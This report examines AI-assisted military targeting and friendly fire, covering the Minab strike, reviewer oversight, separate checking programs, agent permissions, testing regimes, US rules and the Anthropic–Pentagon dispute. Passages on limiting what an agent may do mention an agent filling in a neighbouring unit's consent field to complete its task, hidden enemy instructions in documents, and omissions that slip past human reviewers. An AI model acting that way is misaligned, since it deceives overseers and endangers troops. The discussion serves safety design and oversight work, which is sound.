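The strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is the best public evidence of how a series of reviewers can all miss the same error. It was not friendly fire, and some of the protections that failed differ from those that guard against friendly fire. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Most of what is known comes from officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg, and other outlets have repeated their account.

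Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces were probably responsible for the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The later investigation reconstructed how the strike resulted from the outdated database entry, which had gone uncorrected despite an analyst's 2019 note.

Satellite images showed evidence against the entry: walls between the school and the neighbouring military area, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Some of these changes were almost ten years old.

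Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target. According to the officials, confidence that the site was military remained high at every stage. It is unclear what each reviewer looked at. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* lists old images among the causes that investigators identified, so the imagery specialists may have been checking an outdated entry against outdated pictures. A lawyer who receives a target labelled "military compound" can assess whether attacking a military compound is lawful, but that assessment does not check whether the label is correct.

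The reviewers were also short of time. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Jason Crow and Elizabeth Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the loss of such staff across the department, citing a May 2026 evaluation by the Pentagon's inspector general.

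AI's role is much less certain. Officials said some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. If so, they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound, which is an omission error, a form of automation bias. Palantir denies that its software was at fault. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since officials may prefer to put some of the blame on the software and Palantir has a contract to protect.

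David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He may well be right, but that person could have relied entirely on what Maven displayed, so a human decision does not show how much the software contributed.

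It is also unclear from the public evidence whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Staff working by hand would have used the same database and could have made the same mistake, but they might not have been able to prepare so many targets in a few days. With a shorter list, they might have left out the school or had time to look at a recent picture of it.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. That finding concerns the conduct of the United States and does not establish what the software did.

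The Pentagon's own report could answer some of these questions. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections in November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had still not stated the causes. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contain measures intended to force the report's release.

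Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, want inspectors general to investigate both Minab and the Chinese ship. They also want to know whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting have gone undisclosed. Their letter relies on press reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* cautions that the material they released does not independently establish either failure.

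In the ship case, the underlying intelligence contradicted the report, so anyone who went back to it could find the mistake. At Minab, the main database was itself wrong. Checking it would have seemed to confirm the error, and a reviewer needed a recent image or the analyst's 2019 note to find it. The Minab case is more relevant to friendly fire, because A Company's outdated position is also an error in the database, and an officer who checks the agent's answer against the database will find that they agree.

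### What a reviewer needs

Time is the easiest condition to state and measure, but it is not enough. The AWACS crew over Iraq in 1994 had eight minutes and still did not intervene. An extra hour at Minab would have helped only if someone had used it to check something other than the existing entry.

Reviewers therefore also need independent evidence, which comes from a different source. A second screen that draws on the same database does not count, and neither does the model's explanation of its recommendation. For the farm, independent evidence could be a radio call to A Company, the written order for its advance, or a fresh look through the drone's camera. The reviewer must be able to get at least one of these in the time available.

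Someone who finds a problem must also be able to refuse. A "reject" button is not enough if an officer's superiors count how many targets the section approves each day and ask for an explanation only when it turns one down. The officer will then need to be quite sure of an objection before raising it, but will face no consequences for a doubtful approval unless it goes wrong. Refusal is hardest for junior staff, who are often the people closest to the data.

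Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop also affects what they can achieve by withholding approval. A human in the loop who needs another five minutes to check can hold up the action, but with a human on the loop, the action goes ahead if time runs out while they are still checking.

The last condition is skill. An officer has to know what a good plan looks like to recognise a bad one, and people learn this largely by making plans themselves. Medicine again provides some evidence. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain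 part of the decline. Still, the decline appeared within months, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

Military staffs could lose skill in the same way. The defence official who refuses to look at any product that has not been through AI may be teaching staff to use the tool but giving them less practice working without it. Officers who trained before these tools arrived can compare a model's plan with hundreds that they or their colleagues wrote. Their successors may not be able to, so oversight that works today could weaken over the next ten years even if the rules and software stay the same.

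These conditions depend on one another. Even a skilled officer will approve what is on the screen if there is no time to check it, and with plenty of time but no other source to check it against, the officer can only reread it. If any of the four conditions is missing, a person may formally approve every strike but have little chance of stopping a bad one. Patriot crews in 2003 were in roughly this position.

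### Staffs without AI make mistakes too

People who favour wider use of AI can reply that no human staff has met this standard. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office nearby. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that his agency had used a flawed method to locate the office, that the databases meant to catch such errors did not have the embassy's correct location, and that none of the reviews detected the mistake. An intelligence officer doubted that they had the right building and tried to raise the matter, but the strike went ahead.

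This closely resembles Minab, though no language model was involved. Outdated databases, reviews that share an assumption and warnings that do not reach the right person are old problems. People also made the mistakes that led to the shootdowns over Iraq in 1994 and the Red Sea in 2024. Not every error in an AI-assisted headquarters is caused by the AI, and removing it would not necessarily make friendly troops safer.

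A model could improve oversight. It doesn't get tired, and it can compare every proposed target with every available report, including notes in systems that human reviewers rarely open. If such a tool had been able to read the analyst's 2019 note, it might have connected the note with the school. Palantir's new function for rechecking intelligence is meant to do something similar, though the company has not published how well it works.

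The reply is weaker on scale. The planners in the Belgrade case spent weeks of work proposing one wrong building. A staff that can propose 1,000 targets in a day can repeat the same kind of mistake many times before anyone discovers the first. Human planners also make different mistakes from one another, so colleagues have a chance to notice them. If every headquarters uses the same model and database, a single flaw can affect them all.

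An experiment could test whether staffs with a language model endanger their own side more often than staffs without one. Goh and colleagues needed only 50 participants to compare doctors with a language model, doctors without one and the model alone. A military version would give officers with and without a model the same proposed strikes, place friendly troops near some of the targets and count how many of those strikes each group approved. Until an army publishes such a comparison, the ship and Minab cases cannot show whether AI has made reviewers better or worse at their job, because nobody knows how a staff without it would have handled them.

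## Which tests and design choices reduce the risk?

The most promising safeguard is a simple program, separate from the language model, that checks every proposed strike against friendly positions and coordination lines. It allows for how old the position data is, and it can work even when the model is wrong. Other design choices make the model's errors easier to see or limit what an agent can do, and tests can measure how many errors still get through.

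The evidence for these measures comes from simulations, civilian tests and past accidents. No armed force has published a trial showing that any of the measures prevents friendly fire in a headquarters that uses a language model.

### A separate check on every strike

The checking program reads the coordinates in the final message to the guns and measures their distance from friendly positions and coordination lines. It gets those positions and lines directly from the systems that hold them. It should not take positions from the agent, because it would then repeat the agent's mistakes. This check can catch a wrong digit in a grid reference or a missing call to another headquarters, even when the agent's plan looks convincing.

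The best evidence is the rule-based program of 2011, which did well in a simulated battle but had up-to-date positions to work with. A program that looked only for friendly units recorded within 500 metres of the target would have approved the strike on A Company, whose recorded position was two kilometres from the farm. The program therefore has to allow for movement, and should warn the officer if:

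distance from target to last reported position ≤ (speed × age of report) + danger distance of the weapon

A Company could have walked up to 2.7 kilometres. Adding 500 metres for the weapon gives 3.2 kilometres, so the program would warn the officer about a target two kilometres away. If the program also had the current coordination line, there would be a second reason for the warning.

The check cannot protect a unit that is missing from its data, such as an allied patrol that reports to a different system. It also cannot detect a false position that an enemy has planted.

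### A limit on the age of data

A stricter version does not propose fire when the position data for nearby friendly units is older than a set limit. This addresses a problem seen in the *WARBENCH* tests, where models tended to answer from whatever information remained instead of requesting what was missing. Ordinary code should enforce the limit, since a model may not follow a written instruction every time.

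Choosing the limit is difficult because units move at different speeds:

| Age of last report | Possible movement on foot (4 km/h) | Possible movement by vehicle (30 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.3 km | 2.5 km |
| 10 minutes | 0.7 km | 5 km |
| 20 minutes | 1.3 km | 10 km |
| 40 minutes | 2.7 km | 20 km |

A 20-minute limit on the age of position reports might be reasonable for infantry but far too long for tanks. After 40 minutes without a report, a vehicle could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. If the enemy jams the radios, every position becomes too old at about the same time, and the system would stop proposing fire when troops might need it most. Patriot became useless against ballistic missiles in 2003 when its crews had to ask permission for every shot, so a system that flatly refuses to propose fire could also be dangerous.

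A more practical design would hold back the proposal, name the unit whose position is uncertain and show the officer how to contact it. The officer could proceed after recording how they had confirmed that the area was clear. If this happened dozens of times a day, officers might start confirming without checking, so testers would also need to measure how often they do.

Information about targets also needs an age limit. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally recheck a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. Software could make the comparison automatically whenever a target's entry is older than a set limit, without waiting for a reviewer to become suspicious. An internet search might also have revealed the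 school.

### Labels and citations that stay with a report

The false report about the Chinese ship looked like any other intelligence report. A label on each statement could have recorded where and when it originated and what the AI had done with it. Software would have to keep the label attached whenever someone copied, summarised or reformatted the statement. Labels would also help when several agents repeat one observation. If the labels on two documents about the farm name the same drone camera, a program can count them as one source.

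A label that says only "AI-assisted" would soon mean very little, because staff use AI for so many documents. Labels should show whether a model corrected the spelling or concluded what was in the ship's cargo. No one has tested whether labels would make officers check more.

Citations link each statement in an answer to the passage that supports it, which makes it easier to find hallucinations and places where the answer leaves out the source's doubts. A program can check that a quoted passage exists, but checking that the passage supports the statement is harder. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), a US Air Force officer's framework for judging language models, identifies several gaps, including the lack of a standard measure of how well answers can be traced to their sources.

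Citations do little about omissions, which made up most of the failures in the mission analysis test. They can also make an outdated claim look reliable. For example, the agent could correctly cite the 08:30 report for A Company's position when that position is out of date, so every citation should show the time of the report. For predictions, Probasco and colleagues recommend showing the evidence behind the probability. An officer can judge "unrest followed in 90% of cases with these signs" better than "there is a 90% chance of an uprising".

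### Limits on what an agent may do

An agent may need permission to read the position database, but not to change it. It could be allowed to draft a request for artillery fire but not to send it. The field that records a neighbouring unit's consent could accept entries only from that unit's own account, so the agent could not fill it in to complete its task. These limits also reduce the harm from instructions that an enemy has hidden in a document, because the agent cannot take actions it has no permission for.

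In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, suggests a similar division of work. A general model may organise the task, but the work itself should go to specialised agents or, better still, to single-purpose functions that have passed their tests. In the A Company example, the model would interpret the officer's request, and a conventional program would find the coordinates and measure the distances.

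The model could still choose the wrong function or enter the wrong unit's name in the right one. Permissions also can't stop an agent from leaving out information, such as the report that shows friendly troops at the farm.

### When the system fails

According to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), which leaves fewer alternatives if it stops working. A headquarters could lose its language model because a network fails or, as happened with Claude, because the supplier and the government have a dispute.

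Staff therefore need a practised fallback. They could save a copy of the friendly positions and coordination lines every few minutes to a computer that works without the network, and agree in advance who may approve fire and which radio calls must be made before anyone fires. The software should also make its failures obvious. The sailors on USS Gettysburg did not know that their IFF was down, and an officer who receives half a briefing from a language model may likewise not realise that the rest is missing.

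Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to make any deployment reversible and to set criteria for when to restrict or end it. An army can test reversibility by switching the system off without warning during an exercise and comparing the staff's speed and errors before and after. Staff will probably get slower unless they regularly practise without it, which takes time away from other training.

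### Approval for a named use

A general certificate that a model is safe for military use is little evidence that it can find A Company's latest position. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI systems, DoDM 5000.101, instead uses an assurance case (Courtney 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). This is a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for particular conditions. For example, the claim might be that "this version extracts grid references from typed English patrol reports, makes no more than one error in 10,000, and passes every result to a program that checks the format."

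The manual divides testing into three stages: the model alone, the model connected to other systems, and the whole system in operational use. The government's test data must be independent of the contractor's training data, so that the model cannot do well just because it was trained on the answers.

Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, finds that each service still decides for itself how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force approves a model, the Navy does not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case. The manual also does not require testers to attack the model, for example with hidden instructions, so a system could pass and still be easy to deceive.

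To save time, he proposes three levels of certification. Chatbots and document summaries would get an automated check within 72 hours. Intelligence aids that one service had already certified would get a 15-day review by another, and targeting tools would need a full assurance case. This would put the most effort into the tools that seem most dangerous, but the level should depend on what people will do with the output, because a bad summary can endanger A Company as much as a faulty targeting tool.

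Approving a system for one use reduces the risk only if people keep to that use. Probasco and colleagues want operators of systems that support lethal decisions to pass an examination, and commanders to reassess frequently whether the whole unit can use the system properly. Software could also refuse requests outside the approved use, though it would miss some of them.

### Tests that resemble the real job

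Testers should put each case to a model several times and in several wordings. Suppose an agent warns about A Company 88% of the time. A tester who asks once has a 12% chance of finding that the warning is sometimes missing. With five wordings and five runs of each, the chance of seeing at least one missing warning is 1 − 0.88²⁵, or about 96%, if the runs are independent.

A case should count as a failure if the warning is missing from any of the 25 answers. But the 25 answers still count as only one case when testers calculate the highest error rate consistent with zero failures. A test with 300 different cases would need 7,500 answers, which software could score because the testers know where they placed the friendly troops. The test would not show how the model behaves in situations that nobody thought to include.

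Exercises can test the model and its users together by making some position reports late, missing or false. If organisers keep an accurate record of where everyone is, they can count how many dangerous proposals the agent makes, how many the separate check stops and how many the officers approve. Planted errors would reveal more than a questionnaire, because officers can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

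This kind of testing is hard even for ordinary weapons. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's independent operational test office, rated the testing of 16 of 26 systems as adequate, six as partly adequate and four as inadequate. Reasons for the lower ratings included a lack of operational testing before early use and test versions that differed from those in service. But testing also finds problems, and the office judged only four of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess to be fully effective.

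### Retesting and reporting near misses

After an update, testers should repeat the old cases and add new ones that neither the supplier nor the model has seen. The headquarters can keep the old version until the new one passes. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's January 2026 instruction to make the latest models available within 30 days of public release. According to Courtney, the services routinely take three to six months or longer just to authorise software for their networks.

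War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* argues that the traditional "test now, deploy forever" approach no longer works for models that change constantly. It also argues that rushed evaluation is self-defeating, because operators will avoid a tool whose weaknesses nobody has identified. In May the department expanded the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each released a new version every three months, testers would have to test 32 versions a year, each for every approved use.

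Delay also carries a risk, because the new version may make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces. Automated tests could cover much of what needs checking within 30 days. Exercises with trained officers take longer to organise, so it would make sense to release a new version for drafting text first and for targeting later.

Even good tests will miss some errors, so near misses are valuable. If people catch nine out of ten dangerous proposals, there will be about nine near misses for every one that gets through. To learn from them, a headquarters has to record the question, the model's version, the documents it retrieved, its answer and the reviewer's decision. Probasco and colleagues suggest that each unit appoint an AI safety officer, like the weapons safety officers many units already have, to collect reports and pass them on. They also want armed forces to publish some of the reports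 so that others can learn from them. The public knows about the Chinese ship only because officials spoke to reporters anonymously. People will report few near misses if they expect to be punished for them.

### Large general models or smaller military ones?

Some critics would rather replace the large commercial models. Tyler Saltsman, chief executive of EdgeRunner AI, argues in an interview carried by The Western Journal that general models are poorly suited to some military tasks because they lack training in military doctrine and terminology. He recommends smaller models that run on local computers. His company sells such models, has raised $17.5 million to develop them and has a Space Force contract, so he has a financial interest in this advice.

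His case has some independent support. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who warned about friendly fire, also prefers task-specific systems with limited autonomy and no internet connection. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said the chatbot in the ship case was not designed for targeting and probably should not have been used for it.

A local model keeps working when the connection to a distant data centre fails, and the army decides when its version changes, which makes retesting much easier to schedule. But an army can also run a large model on its own computers if it has the model's files, so these advantages come more from local control than from small size. Small models matter most for troops who carry their computers.

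A smaller model may be no easier to test. Unlike a radar classifier, a small language model trained on thousands of military manuals still accepts any question unless its developers restrict it to certain tasks.

It may also be less capable. In *WARBENCH*, the model small enough to run on a laptop missed far more legal limits than the best large model. It had no special military training, though, so a specialised small model could still perform well. Nobody has published a comparison of EdgeRunner's models with the latest general models on cases involving friendly troops.

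Saltsman also blames the Minab strike on AI trained on old data. But a model with perfect knowledge of military doctrine could have repeated the outdated database entry.

Large and small models can also work together. An army could run the same test cases on each alone and on both combined, then choose the set-up that misses the fewest dangerous strikes at an acceptable speed.

### Who does the testing in the United States?

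The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered it to cut its staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the effects.

According to GAO data, the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The team for land and expeditionary warfare had the deepest cut, from 19 posts to five. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some entries were combined. Even with the shorter list, there were nearly four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with about three before the cuts.

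The reorganisation streamlined some processes. But staff told GAO that they now oversaw more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and that this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also feared that the services might avoid some tests by using a fast-track route for buying weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more fast-track programmes, but had only 15 on its list in February 2026.

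DOT&E wrote in March that it needs people with expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the risks of AI systems. The services may struggle to fill the gap. GAO found in a separate review that the services' test policies generally went no further than department-wide policy in adopting leading practices.

### What has the Pentagon published about Maven and Agent Network?

The Pentagon has published no results from operational tests of Maven or Agent Network. DOT&E's annual report has no chapter on Maven, and its oversight list of 30 September 2025 omits Maven but includes older command-and-control systems. DOT&E may have added Maven since then, because the order to make it a program of record came in March 2026. Agent Network began too late to be on the September list.

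The Department of War's inspector general has examined one part of Maven's introduction in the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, but the report's findings and single recommendation are classified. The recommendation remains open. Agent Network is one of seven priority AI projects that were due to hold initial demonstrations by July 2026. War on the Rocks reported in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

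Secret tests of Maven may have gone well, and there are good reasons to withhold details that would help an enemy deceive it. However, DOT&E already publishes unclassified chapters on sensitive weapons such as the F-35 fighter. Without revealing the test cases, a similar chapter on Maven could state which tasks and model versions the testers covered, how many cases had friendly troops near the target, and how many of those dangers the system missed.

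## What do the rules require, and who decides how these models may be used?

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons requires human judgement and realistic testing, but it probably does not apply to a language model that only recommends a target. President Trump ordered a revision of the rule in June 2026, and Congress is considering bills that would go further. For now, the Pentagon's leaders largely decide what staffs may do with these models, through internal orders and contracts. Anthropic tried to retain some control over two of those decisions and lost its place as a supplier.

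### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can act partly or wholly by themselves. It is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Friendly fire fits this definition.

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, identify and rank potential targets. Both must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

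The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called this vagueness deliberate, because the right level of human judgment depends on the situation. This is reasonable because a crew facing a ballistic missile can't deliberate for as long as a staff choosing a building to bomb. But an officer can't tell from the text whether a glance at each target is enough.

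The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Its display must show whether the system is working properly, information the sailors on USS Gettysburg lacked about their IFF. After later software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

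Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for this exemption, despite its friendly-fire record in 2003. The testing rules would still apply to it.

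The directive permits weapons that engage targets without further human input, provided they meet its conditions. It therefore does not require a human in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

### Software that only recommends a target

The directive excludes unguided munitions and "systems that are not weapon systems". Suppose an agent recommends artillery fire on the farm where A Company has stopped, an officer approves, and a gun crew fires unguided shells. The result is an unintended engagement, but the directive probably covers no part of this chain because the agent has no weapon, the gun does not select targets, and the shells are unguided. The directive would apply if a developer built the same software into an armed drone.

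Just Security finds it unclear how to classify agents that propose courses of action. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would extend the directive's tests to these agents. However, almost every program in a headquarters, including weather forecasting software, contributes to some strike. A workable definition would need to be limited, for example to software that identifies targets, checks for friendly troops or recommends an attack.

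Other Pentagon policies do cover such software, including the testing manual that calls for assurance cases and the department's ethical principles for AI. The principles require every AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses", which is hard to reconcile with giving staff a model that will answer almost any question.

### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known.

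Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official under President Biden, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a rewrite. He trusts the military to want reliable weapons but thinks Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy could be out of date within six months.

In April, the US military approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The latest public edition is from 2018. The new edition says that people currently initiate actions, but future systems may have AI initiate them "with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous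 ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Like its promises about Agent Network, this response does not specify who makes the earlier decisions.

### What Congress may add

The 2026 defence authorisation act, which is already law, includes a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The bills for 2027 would go much further.

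*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version of the bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would turn the directive's review process into law and require ways for people to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection and collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it.

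A House amendment deals more directly with language models. It would require a policy for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. That description clearly includes the agent in the A Company example, but the Pentagon would write the policy.

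Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act is narrower. Her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), lists three prohibited uses: launching nuclear weapons, domestic mass surveillance, and lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. The agent's recommendation would remain legal because an officer approves it. Slotkin introduced the bill in March and told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that she expected it to become part of the defence bill. The committee's text does ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but Liang traces most of its language to a different bill, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

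Senator Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, has the most useful provision for preventing friendly fire. It would require systems to show operators, in nearly real time, the quality and sufficiency of the data the systems rely on. For A Company, that could mean a warning that the position report is 40 minutes old. The bill covers AI that recommends targets or courses of action only when it is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, so it might not cover a separate program in a headquarters.

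| Rule or proposal | Latest known status | Does it cover an agent that only recommends a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force; revision overdue | Probably not, unless the agent is part of a weapon system |
| Senate defence bill | Approved in committee, stalled in the full Senate | Partly, through a requirement for human judgement in planning attacks |
| House amendment on AI policy | Proposed for the House defence bill | Yes |
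| AI Guardrails Act | Introduced, not law | No, if a person approves the strike |
| Schiff's bill | Introduced, not law | Only if the agent counts as part of a weapon system |

The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after that, so his proposals will probably return even if the bills fail.

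### The law of war and the rules of allies

The law of war mainly protects civilians and people who are out of the fight, such as prisoners and the wounded. It forbids attacks on the school in Minab, but an army that shells its own troops by mistake has not normally committed a war crime. Friendly fire is mostly covered by safety rules, rules of engagement and military discipline. So a lawyer reviewing a strike may correctly find it lawful even when friendly troops are at the target.

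No binding treaty deals specifically with language models in command and control. Just Security reports that governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention for more than ten years without agreeing on a definition, and that the UN has missed its goal of a binding ban by 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states want to regulate or ban these weapons. Even a complete ban would still allow military staffs to use a model that recommends targets to a person.

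Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires many US allies, though not the United States, to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. The check does not measure danger to their own troops. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

### The argument over pace

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment" (AI that does not behave quite as its users want). Its supporters argue that rivals are also adopting AI and that troops can die while a useful tool is awaiting approval. Their best example is drones, one of which killed six US soldiers in Kuwait in March.

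Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this reasoning in a September memo on drone defences, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Reusing another service's tests saves time and adds little risk if the conditions are the same. The rule on rejections is riskier because it makes refusing more work, which could discourage justified objections.

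Admiral Frank Bradley urges care with lethal uses of AI. He leads Special Operations Command, where the false report about the Chinese ship originated. Senator Ruben Gallego fears that the Pentagon will adopt policies before thinking through their consequences, and that removing people from the kill chain will make it easier to go to war. Few on this side want the military to do without AI. In her summary, Slotkin calls for fielding it "at speed and at scale", provided someone has verified that it works.

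The disagreement is therefore largely about how much testing should come first, and evidence could help to settle it. If testing would reveal a dangerous tool, testing before use saves lives on average when:

chance the tool is dangerous × lives it costs per month × months until someone notices > chance it is good × lives it saves per month × months of testing

Suppose a tool has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it causes six deaths a month for five months before anyone notices. Otherwise it saves one life a month, and testing takes two months. Using the tool at once would cause an average of 0.1 × 6 × 5 = 3 deaths, while waiting would fail to prevent an average of 0.9 × 1 × 2 = 1.8, so testing first is better. But if monitoring revealed the danger after two months, using the tool at once would cause an average of only 1.2 deaths and would be the better choice, as advocates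 of speed argue.

The case for speed is thus stronger when an army watches its tools closely after fielding them. Evidence on the Pentagon's monitoring is discouraging. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey, published in October, of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI. The office that helps staff learn these guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

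Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had also taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. A comparison of staffs with and without a model is still missing. For a targeting tool, it could settle the argument if it also measured the harm caused by slow decisions and how long it takes to discover a fault.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

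Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two limits, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

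The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows it to keep a company's products out of military systems. Anthropic challenged this, and in August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

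Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and is the latest known decision. The two designations rest on different laws, so Anthropic's victory over one does not lift the other.

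The case for letting a supplier set limits is that it may know the model best. Its engineers trained the model and see failures reported by customers worldwide. If they believe it is too unreliable to fire a weapon unsupervised, an army has good reason to listen. This expertise supports Anthropic's limit on weapons better than its limit on surveillance, which is mostly about civil liberties. But a company knows less than an army about how soldiers will use the model and what will happen if they go without it.

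The government argues that a military cannot depend on a tool that its supplier can change or withdraw during a war. Losing the software that shows a headquarters where friendly units are could itself cause friendly fire. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight. But Congress has left much of this undecided. "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law", Slotkin told Pentagon nominees at a hearing, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*.

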